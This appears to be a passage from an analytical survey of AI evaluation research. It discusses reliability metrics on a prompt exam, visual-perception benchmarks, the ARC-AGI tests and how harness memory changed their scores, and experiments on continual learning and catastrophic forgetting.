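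Eighteen models answered every prompt six times, without tools. The researchers scored them on two quite different things: whether a model can get a prompt right at all, and whether it always does. Let n be the number of attempts at a prompt, and c the number that were right. Now draw k of the n attempts at random. The chance that at least one of them is right is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them are right is called pass^k:

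pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose a model is right in five attempts out of six:

- pass@1 = 5/6 = 0.83
- pass@4 = 1 − 0/15 = 1, because any four attempts must include a right one
- pass^4 = 5/15 = 0.33, because 10 of the 15 possible sets of four include the wrong one

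So the same model looks perfect by one measure and poor by another. To score a whole family, the researchers multiply the pass^4 values of its four prompts, which gives the chance that 16 attempts, four at each prompt, are all right. A model that is right on all six attempts at three of the prompts, and on five of six at the fourth, gets 96% of its answers right (23 of 24), but its family score is only 0.33.

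| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right, whole exam | All 16 right, mathematics and algorithms | All 16 right, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
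| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts had to be right. They got at least one of the 16 attempts right in every family, so Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks and mainly fail to use it consistently. But requiring only one correct attempt is a very lenient test of ability, since a model can pass even if it can never solve three of the four prompts.

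The detailed scores suggest a different explanation for the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It had a 97.9% chance of being right at least once in four tries at the same prompt, and a 97.5% chance of being right all four times. It therefore solved nearly every prompt every time and failed about 2% of them, roughly 11 prompts, nearly every time. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have got 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), instead of 92.4%.

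Weaker models are erratic. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had an 84% chance of solving a prompt at least once in four tries but only a 53% chance of solving it all four times. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed and half from prompts that it sometimes failed. Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer can correct an occasional mistake, but not one the model always makes. Asking a second model may not help either, because models often fail the same prompts. In one family of prompts about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but had little trouble with the other three.

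Consistency matters more when a model works as an agent, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rabanser and others that found agents' consistency from one run to the next had improved more slowly than their accuracy.

An error is less harmful if it comes with a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so users cannot yet treat a Claude model's doubts as evidence that its answer is wrong.

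### A test made from models' failures

The most obvious objection to the exam is that its creators kept only prompts that earlier models had failed. Its error rates therefore don't measure how often a model fails at everyday requests, most of which the collection leaves out. The creators also removed prompts that people found hard. Anyone could build the opposite exam from questions that models usually get right and people get wrong, such as multiplying eight-digit numbers.

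Kelly and colleagues reply that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting prompts, so they did not select the questions to catch those models. This is only a partial answer, because developers build new models in much the same way as old ones, and the new models may have the same weaknesses. The selection does little harm if readers treat the exam as a list of weaknesses, but it makes the exam a misleading estimate of how often models make mistakes.

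The human baseline is a more serious problem for the comparison. People answered the seed prompts with pen and paper, without calculators or the web, typically in about a minute, and were right 90.8% of the time. Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try, although the models' figures cover all four prompts in each family. The 90.8% also overstates human accuracy, because it leaves out the seeds that two or more of the four people got wrong. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time.

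Nobody tested whether a person could answer 16 related questions without a mistake. If each answer had an independent 90.8% chance of being right, which is the human accuracy rate, a person would succeed 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). The true figure is probably higher, because some people are more careful than others and some prompts are easier than others, but there is no evidence that people would beat GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. All four people were right on 86 of the 136 seeds, or 63%. This is a different measure, since it compares four people instead of one person four times, but it does not suggest that people are exceptionally consistent.

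The people also made some of the mistakes we expect from machines. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. GPT-5 might similarly describe Napoleon's South African campaign, which also never happened. Three out of four people missed or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

The exam gives good evidence that different tasks are easy for models and for people, but it does not establish that models are less reliable than people at easy questions. Across the candidate seeds, people did worst on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, at 76%, and best on vision, at 84%. On the final seeds, the models scored 98% on mathematical and algorithmic tasks and 83% on vision. The percentages are not directly comparable, because they come from different sets of prompts, but the order is clearly reversed. This matters when a model replaces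 a person, because an office has ways of catching the mistakes its staff usually make, such as checking the arithmetic, but probably has no check for simple visual tasks like counting the mugs on a table.

### Visual perception

Errors of visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count off by one, and the models repeatedly had trouble with partly hidden objects. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models tested, sorted the errors into these groups. Gemini 4 Carbon sorted them again and put the visual share at 72%, so the result does not depend on one model's judgement. The share is high partly because 58% of the prompts contain images, but the models also answered prompts with images wrongly at least about twice as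 often as those without.

More reasoning hardly helps with vision questions. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its chance of getting all 16 attempts right rose from 55.1% to 97.5% in mathematics and algorithms, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% in vision. This makes sense if the model misreads the image at the start. It can check a sum by writing out the steps, but if it mistakes five mugs for four, reasoning from that count will not correct the error.

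*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's AI laboratory Seed, tests perception on its own. Its 2,876 questions about images cover skills such as reading distorted text, following a line through crossings and recognising mirror images. The researchers kept a question only if three adults each solved it independently within 60 seconds and nobody could answer it without the picture. They then removed questions that were already easy for models.

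The eight models had three tries at each question, which counted as solved if any try was right. GPT-6 Astra did best, at 65.6%, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at 63.9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 84% of the line-tracing questions and 80% of those on mirror images. The models did by far the worst on counting, where none solved more than 27.5% of the questions.

Models sometimes give the usual answer instead of reading what is there. In one comic strip, a jagged speech bubble contains the misspelled word "cirto". All four models shown it, including GPT-6 Astra, read it in all three attempts as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", which is what such a bubble would normally say. The same habit appears in 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, where models solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. In another picture, zigzag stripes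 form the outline of a panda, but the models picked out an ear or a stripe and answered "cat", "tiger" or "fox".

HumanSightBench has the same bias as Google's exam and discloses less about it. It does not say which models were used to screen the questions or how many questions were removed. People score 100% by construction, which shows only that three particular adults answered each question correctly. One counting example has 106 rings of the right colour, and it is surprising that three people all reached exactly 106 within a minute. GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, so it was certainly not counting in any ordinary sense, but some of these questions seem harder than the benchmark's description suggests. The 131 counting questions also make up under 5% of the benchmark.

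Even with these reservations, the two studies found the same weakness, although different companies built them from different images. The gap between current models and people is real, because ordinary work in a kitchen, a warehouse or a hospital includes counting objects and seeing which way something points. Su and colleagues suggest that an agent should go back to the image while it reasons instead of relying on its first description. They have not tested whether this would help, or whether more training on such images would be enough.

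Visual perception is improving quickly. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.6% overall, up from 37.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and 27.5% on counting, up from 10.7%. Su and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which beat GPT-6 Astra by 16 percentage points on the vision part of Humanity's First Exam, so their best result may already be out of date.

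## Tests of learning an unfamiliar task

A model may do well on a test because it can work out new problems or because its developers trained it on thousands of similar ones, and the score is the same either way. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that this makes skill a poor measure of intelligence. Engineers who know a task in advance can produce almost any level of skill at it with enough training data or hand-written rules. The result mostly reflects their own work, as it did with Deep Blue. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns skills that neither it nor its developers had prepared for.

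### Chollet's measure

Chollet's formal definition starts from how much of a task's solution a system could not have taken directly from its training. He calls this the generalisation difficulty. He divides it by the help the system had, which consists of priors (relevant knowledge built in from the start) and experience (relevant information received while learning). Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks and levels of skill, the idea is:

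intelligence = average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but the first would score far higher on Chollet's measure. The more prior training a system needed to reach a given level of skill, the lower its score on that measure.

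Nobody can calculate this for a real system because, like Legg and Hutter's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, and because the developers of large models do not publish most of their training data. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

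Chollet designed a test so that all test-takers would, as far as possible, have the same small amount of relevant prior knowledge and experience. Every problem is new and requires only "core knowledge" that children usually have before the age of four, such as the persistence of objects, simple counting and basic geometry.

### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and two attempts to draw the grid the rule would produce from it. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

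In one of the public training puzzles, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background. In the second grid, every black area completely enclosed by green lines has turned yellow, and everything else is unchanged. The solver has to work out that enclosed areas turn yellow, then fill in those areas of the new grid.

People find most of these puzzles easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. Machines did badly for years. The winner of a 2020 contest reached about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. ARC Prize, the foundation started by Chollet and Mike Knoop that now runs the tests, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3,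 an early model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles.

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), it kept the grids but left out puzzles that near-trivial methods could solve. The new puzzles may require several steps or use symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the examples. A typical one takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle, but *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that the average person scored 60 to 75%, depending on the set of puzzles. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%.

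Some of this progress may have come from practice. The puzzle files represent colours as numbers, and ARC Prize did not tell the models which number stood for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 still correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, and Chollet and colleagues concluded that it had seen a lot of ARC material in training. A developer can also have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers automatically, then train it on the successful solutions, and repeat this millions of times. Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose, but could not tell how much it had helped. This is a serious problem for a test of learning, because the score depends on an unknown amount of earlier experience.

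### Games without instructions

For the third version, released in March 2026, ARC Prize set up a small game studio and replaced the puzzles with 135 games. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo key and a click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games are turn-based, so speed does not matter.

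In the game cd82, for example, one action turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner.

Only 25 of the games are public. The other 110 are harder and deliberately different, so that practicing on the public ones helps little. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 of those 110, the "semi-private" set, and keeps the other 55 for its competition.

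The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, then:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If the baseline for a level is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, so a model that matches the baseline on the first three and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score.

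The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who played at a test centre in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who completed it.

At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two people finished each game. The results for the public games in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 finished games in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. To score 100%, a person would have to finish every game as efficiently as the typical person who succeeds at it, which is much better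 than most people did.

### From below 1% to 100%

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by these two models. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 identified what the bucket and the paint did within six moves, but it never worked out that it should copy the pattern. Both models tended to mistake the games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 played one game about combining keys as if it were *Breakout*. In another game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level with a wrong theory of what clicking did, and kept using that theory throughout the second level, where it did not work.

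Scores rose quickly from July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and, two weeks later, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, and its scores differed widely.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
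| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard scores for the October and November models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's table gives one score per model without naming the harness. But the highest score in the standard harness is Fable 5.2's 81.2%, so every score above 97% must come from the Provider Adapter.

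Many other new models still did very poorly. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% in September, and Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 2.8% in October.

### What the two harnesses keep

According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), the standard harness sent the model the current screen at each turn and saved its reply, an action and perhaps a short note, but discarded its private reasoning. The model therefore had to work out the game again at every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold no more than about 42 screens.

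OpenAI's alternative changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it replaced the older part of the conversation with a summary when the conversation became too long (called compaction). On the public games, these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its text output to a sixth. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter works the same way, using whatever memory features a model's developer provides.

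Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses, so the gap of 37 percentage points comes from what the model could retain from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, which show that memory mattered far more than extra reasoning. In the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, they ranged only from 96.7%, with reasoning switched off, to 99.9%.

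In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low reasoning effort. This odd result fits the explanation above, because without private reasoning the model probably reasoned in its visible reply, which the harness kept.

The missing memory also casts doubt on ARC Prize's conclusion from the spring that models detected what an action did but could not use that observation to build an understanding of the game. A model that loses its reasoning after each move would fail in much the same way. But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol still scored only 38.3% on the easier public games with both settings on, and Astra scored over 96% on harder games two months later.

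### Which score to use

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The standard harness is a reasonable test of note-taking. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in it but scores slightly lower than Astra in the other harness.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, because the human testers kept their thoughts between moves. Even the standard score of 62.7% is higher than the 48% OpenAI estimated for the average tester, and that estimate was for the easier public games.

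TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. With the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a large gain in two months.

The Provider Adapter also differs from harnesses that people built for these games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. In July they reported about 99% on the public games, with models that scored far lower without the harness. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with its own agent system. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, because a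 designer who has seen the games can build the answers into the harness. To show this, it released a harness that gets 100% by replaying human moves.

ARC Prize had good reason to be suspicious. In early tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had tuned on three games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The settings in the Provider Adapter, by contrast, contain nothing about the games, and any developer can use them for other work.

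Memory of this kind can also be built openly, outside a company's product. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) entered the ARC-AGI-3 competition with an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on one graphics card without internet access. The agents tested their guesses with short series of moves. They saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files, which they could still read after the context window had filled up. The system scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. That score also reflects Frieder's work in designing the system's instructions and software for this competition.

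In all these systems the weights stay fixed during play, and what a model learns about a game lasts only as long as the saved text.

### Fewer moves than people, at a higher price

ARC Prize also compared Astra's action count with the human baseline on each level. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. In its notes, it invented a compact shorthand for each game, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for a character's position, load and direction, and wrote out its planned moves in order, which may explain how it used fewer actions. When another harness let it run code, Astra built a small maze-solving program for one game and extended it when guards and moving patrols appeared.

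The comparison is a little unfair to the testers. They earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing for using fewer moves, and ARC Prize asked them to stop after about 20 minutes. It made sense for them to press a few keys to see what happened, while a model can think without a time limit before each move. If ARC Prize had paid people to use as few actions as possible, the human baseline would probably have been lower. Still, each move gives the player information, and Astra needed no more of it than people did.

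Astra cost much more than the human testers, though. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. The standard run, which scored 62.7%, cost $26,098. A human tester cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. If people finished the private games as often as the public ones, each finished game cost $12.78 / 0.42 + $5, or about $35, roughly a tenth of Astra's price. ARC Prize adds that the energy a brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity, but the model's price covers hardware and profit as well as power.

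### How much a perfect score proves

Before these results, ARC Prize had written that people could declare that AGI had arrived once an artificial system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". Astra did so by the foundation's measure of action efficiency. It learned games it had never seen, with no instructions, in fewer moves than people who succeeded at them, which makes it hard to describe as a narrow specialist.

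ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is not claiming Astra is AGI, and that it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Its main reason is that the games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and closed-ended, meaning each has a fixed goal that its designer chose. The player has a handful of actions and unlimited time, and the people who finished a game typically needed about eight minutes. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who disagree, results that arrive weeks later and goals that nobody has fully decided. Success at the games is therefore much stronger evidence about the first few minutes of learning something simple than about learning a job like this.

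The other reservation is that action efficiency counts only the experience a player gets inside the game, while Chollet's own definition also counts everything a system learned beforehand. A language model's training includes far more text, code and descriptions of games than any person could read. Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. The private set rules out memorised solutions, but not practice on thousands of similar tasks, which ARC Prize suspects had already happened with the grid puzzles. Astra might therefore still be a very inefficient learner by Chollet's full measure. People also have prior knowledge, from evolution and years of childhood, and nobody has a good way to compare it with a model's on one scale.

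More detailed experiments could settle part of this. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) proposes making controlled changes to a task, some to its relevant structure and others only to its appearance. A solver that has understood the rule should change its behaviour only when the structure changes. Such a test would show whether a model was using the game's actual rules or a familiar pattern that happened to fit.

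### Predictions that failed

ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because an AI that finished a game might still need far more exploration than a person. It now says this is true of programs that search by brute force but not of the leading language models, which tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

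The January and April 2026 reports both argued that models reason well only in fields that their training covered thoroughly, whereas people are not limited in this way. The designers kept words, numbers and familiar objects out of the games so that such knowledge would not help, yet several models mastered the games within months. The claim was therefore too strong, unless those models had trained on close imitations of the games.

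In January, Chollet and colleagues had also described machines "capable of highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. Astra refutes only the part about efficient adaptation, and only for small games. It discovered rules that somebody else wrote, which is not innovation. ARC Prize is designing ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, around tasks that require new ideas.

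Chollet gave his other criterion for AGI in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once it is impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Under that standard, AGI had not arrived by late 2026, because the best models on HumanSightBench still failed most questions that required counting things in a picture.

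## Experiments on learning after training has ended

GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people needed, but playing them did not change its weights. Language models lack what researchers call continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. After six months in a job, a new employee knows which clients pay late and which deadlines are real, although nobody ever wrote these things down for her. A language model starts every session with only what it learned in training and whatever its harness has saved, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

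### Why developers keep the weights fixed

A developer could in principle keep training a model while people are using it. One practical reason not to is that millions of people share the same weights, so anything the model learned from one customer's files could turn up in its answers to another. Users could also deliberately teach it to behave badly. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and took it offline within a day because users had got it to post racist messages.

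Testing is another obstacle. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, not the computing time. A deployed model collects benchmark results, security reviews and sometimes an outside body's approval, all of which apply to one exact set of parameters. The paper proposes a way to keep training a model without changing the released file. That might help with the paperwork, but the tests measured the model's behaviour, which changes when it learns.

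### How new training overwrites old

The technical obstacle is easiest to see in a very small network. Suppose a café trains one to predict a customer's bill, using two weights, a and b:

bill = a × coffees + b × cakes

Both weights start at zero. The first training example is one coffee and one cake, which cost £4 together. Both inputs contribute equally, so training raises both weights to 2 (a = 2 and b = 2), and the network gives the correct total. The second example is a coffee on its own, which costs £3. This order contains no cake, so training changes only a, to 3. The network now gives the correct price for a coffee, but its total for a coffee and a cake, which was correct before, is now 3 + 2 = £5.

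The network could have learned both lessons, since a = 3 and b = 1 satisfies them. Training missed this solution because each step used only the current lesson. Repeating the first lesson and then the second lowers the predicted bill for a coffee and a cake to £4.50. Another round lowers it to £4.25, and further rounds bring it closer to £4. Mixing old examples with new ones is called replay. It works, but the developer has to keep the old data and train on it again every time, and for a large language model the old data includes much of the internet.

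Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect, now called catastrophic forgetting, in neural networks in 1989. Each weight in a large network contributes to a vast number of answers, so training the network on almost anything new disturbs what it learned before.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. When the researchers taught each fact by repeating a single statement of it, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts after learning the last one. When they used 24 varied examples of each fact, such as paraphrases, questions and consequences, it correctly answered 46%. The original model scored 91% when it was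 given the fact in the prompt, though under more lenient marking.

Whether a fact survived depended mostly on how the researchers taught the facts that came after it, not on how they taught the fact itself. The model correctly answered 8 to 9% of questions about the original fact after ten later facts taught by repetition, compared with 44 to 48% after ten taught with varied examples. The overwriting was also less complete than in the café, because part of the knowledge stayed in the weights even when the model could no longer use it. When a fact taught by repetition had faded so far that the model failed every question about it, the model still typically kept 69% of the rise in probability that training had given to the original statement.

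Twenty facts are fewer than most employees pick up on their first morning.

### What the workarounds keep and lose

Developers have four common ways of making up for fixed weights.

| Workaround | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Long context | Everything in the session, word for word | The oldest material once the window is full, and all of it when the session ends |
| Saved notes | Whatever the model wrote down, across sessions | Details that seemed unimportant at the time, and skills that are hard to put into words |
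| Retrieval | A whole archive, unchanged | Anything the search fails to find |
| Small add-on weights | New facts and habits, with the original weights intact | Earlier lessons, when the developer trains the add-on again |

In retrieval, software searches an archive for passages that seem relevant to the question and puts them into the context window. *DYNA* (2026) keeps new facts in a knowledge graph, a database of things and the relations between them. The model itself never changes, so it cannot forget anything. Kim (2026), in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, tested a similar external store on 10,000 successive factual updates. With the store, a small model correctly answered 99.9% of the questions about the updated facts and 97.4% of paraphrased ones. Training the facts into the weights gave at most 36.3% and wrecked the model's ability to predict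 ordinary text.

For isolated facts, then, an external store is clearly better than current methods of training. But knowing a job involves more than isolated facts. The survey *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models can retrieve or change a piece of information but don't reliably revise the beliefs that depend on it. An employee who hears that a supplier has gone bankrupt will start worrying about next month's orders, but a retrieval system may bring up the bankruptcy only when somebody asks a question that resembles it.

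Add-on weights come closer to real learning because they change how the model responds to everything. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each large table of weights fixed and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, while two thin tables of 4,000 by 16 have 128,000 in total, or 0.8% as many. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a service that updates a model from feedback on its work in deployment and replays stored experiences to learn more from each one. It cites evidence that low-rank add-ons reduce forgetting, but they do not prevent it. O'Neill and colleagues got their figures of 1% and 46% with add-ons of this type, which they merged into the model after each fact. Forcing successive add-ons to use different parts of the network made almost no difference.

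*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a model twice the size, and none of them did well at everything:

- **Rewriting the model's instructions** after each batch of examples worked fastest. It raised performance on financial questions by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of the gain when the next batch was about biology.
- **Training the model while holding it close to its own earlier answers** preserved its skills across the same batches. But it was bad at learning facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, and it damaged facts that had not changed, on which the model's score fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 out of 1.
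- **Reinforcement learning**, which rewards correct answers, was the best of the weight-changing methods at updating facts. It failed when the task was to predict share prices from company reports, because the reward there depended so much on luck.

An employee has to keep her skills, correct outdated beliefs and ignore flukes, often in the same week. The comparison of methods used one small model with its reasoning switched off, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

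### An exam made of jobs

The closest published test to the new employee's situation is the *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and later assignments build on earlier ones. In one task, a team has built its chip around an old processor design. The agent lists the bug fixes that affect the chip, investigates a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. To pass an assignment, an agent must meet every criterion, 27 on average, and it sees the next one only if it passes.

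The weights stayed fixed, but the harness could carry notes and procedures between assignments and between jobs. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each and 47.7% when it got feedback after a failure and could try once more. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments with feedback and a second attempt.

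These totals look worse than they are, because an agent that fails the first assignment automatically fails the other four. With feedback, Opus 5 passed the first assignment in 103 tasks and the second in 66% of those. When it got far enough to try them, it passed the third assignment in 69% of tasks, the fourth in 85% and the fifth in 70%. Its pass rate therefore did not fall as the work built up, though it was more likely to get that far on easier tasks.

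It is harder to tell whether the agents learned anything. The obvious check is to rerun the same agent with its notes erased before each task and see how much worse it does. The paper describes this comparison but reports no results for it. The same six models averaged 28.2% in one harness (the software around a model) and 16.8% in another, so the harness matters a good deal, but the two may differ in more than memory. An AI grader marked the work. It agreed with people on 96.9% of individual criteria, but one grading error is enough to fail an assignment.

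Opus 5 spent 59 hours on the exam, or about half an hour per job, so the exam covers something like an employee's first morning in each job. The exam did not test GPT-6 Astra or any later model.

### Google's sleep framework

*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares language models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition that kept Henry Molaison from forming new memories. The proposed method imitates sleep, when the brain replays recent experiences and moves them into longer-term storage. A version of the paper dates from September 2025, and Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience on 27 October 2026.

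The model's memory is a chain of blocks that change at different speeds. While the model is "awake", the fast blocks absorb what it reads and the slow ones hardly change. From time to time the model stops taking in new material and goes through two stages:

1. **Consolidation.** The system switches on some unused weights in a slower block. It then trains the enlarged network to reproduce what the smaller one knew, including the recent material. The new knowledge goes mainly into the new weights, so it overwrites less of the old.
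2. **Dreaming.** The model writes its own practice material about what it has learned and trains on it. It receives a reward if this improves its performance, and so learns to write more useful material.

Dreaming builds on SEAL, a 2025 method in which a model also learns to write its own training material. To compare the two, the researchers had models study encyclopaedia passages and then answer questions about them without access to the text.

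| Method | Correct after one passage | Correct after 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No study | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary training on the passages | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The models learned almost nothing from ordinary training on the passages but a lot from practice material about them. This agrees with O'Neill and colleagues' finding on varied examples. Most of the gain comes from dreaming, and the lead over SEAL is small, at 29 of the 974 questions with 200 passages. The model still got more than half the questions wrong. Because it was trained on all 200 passages in a single run, this part of the experiment did not test whether later passages overwrote earlier ones.

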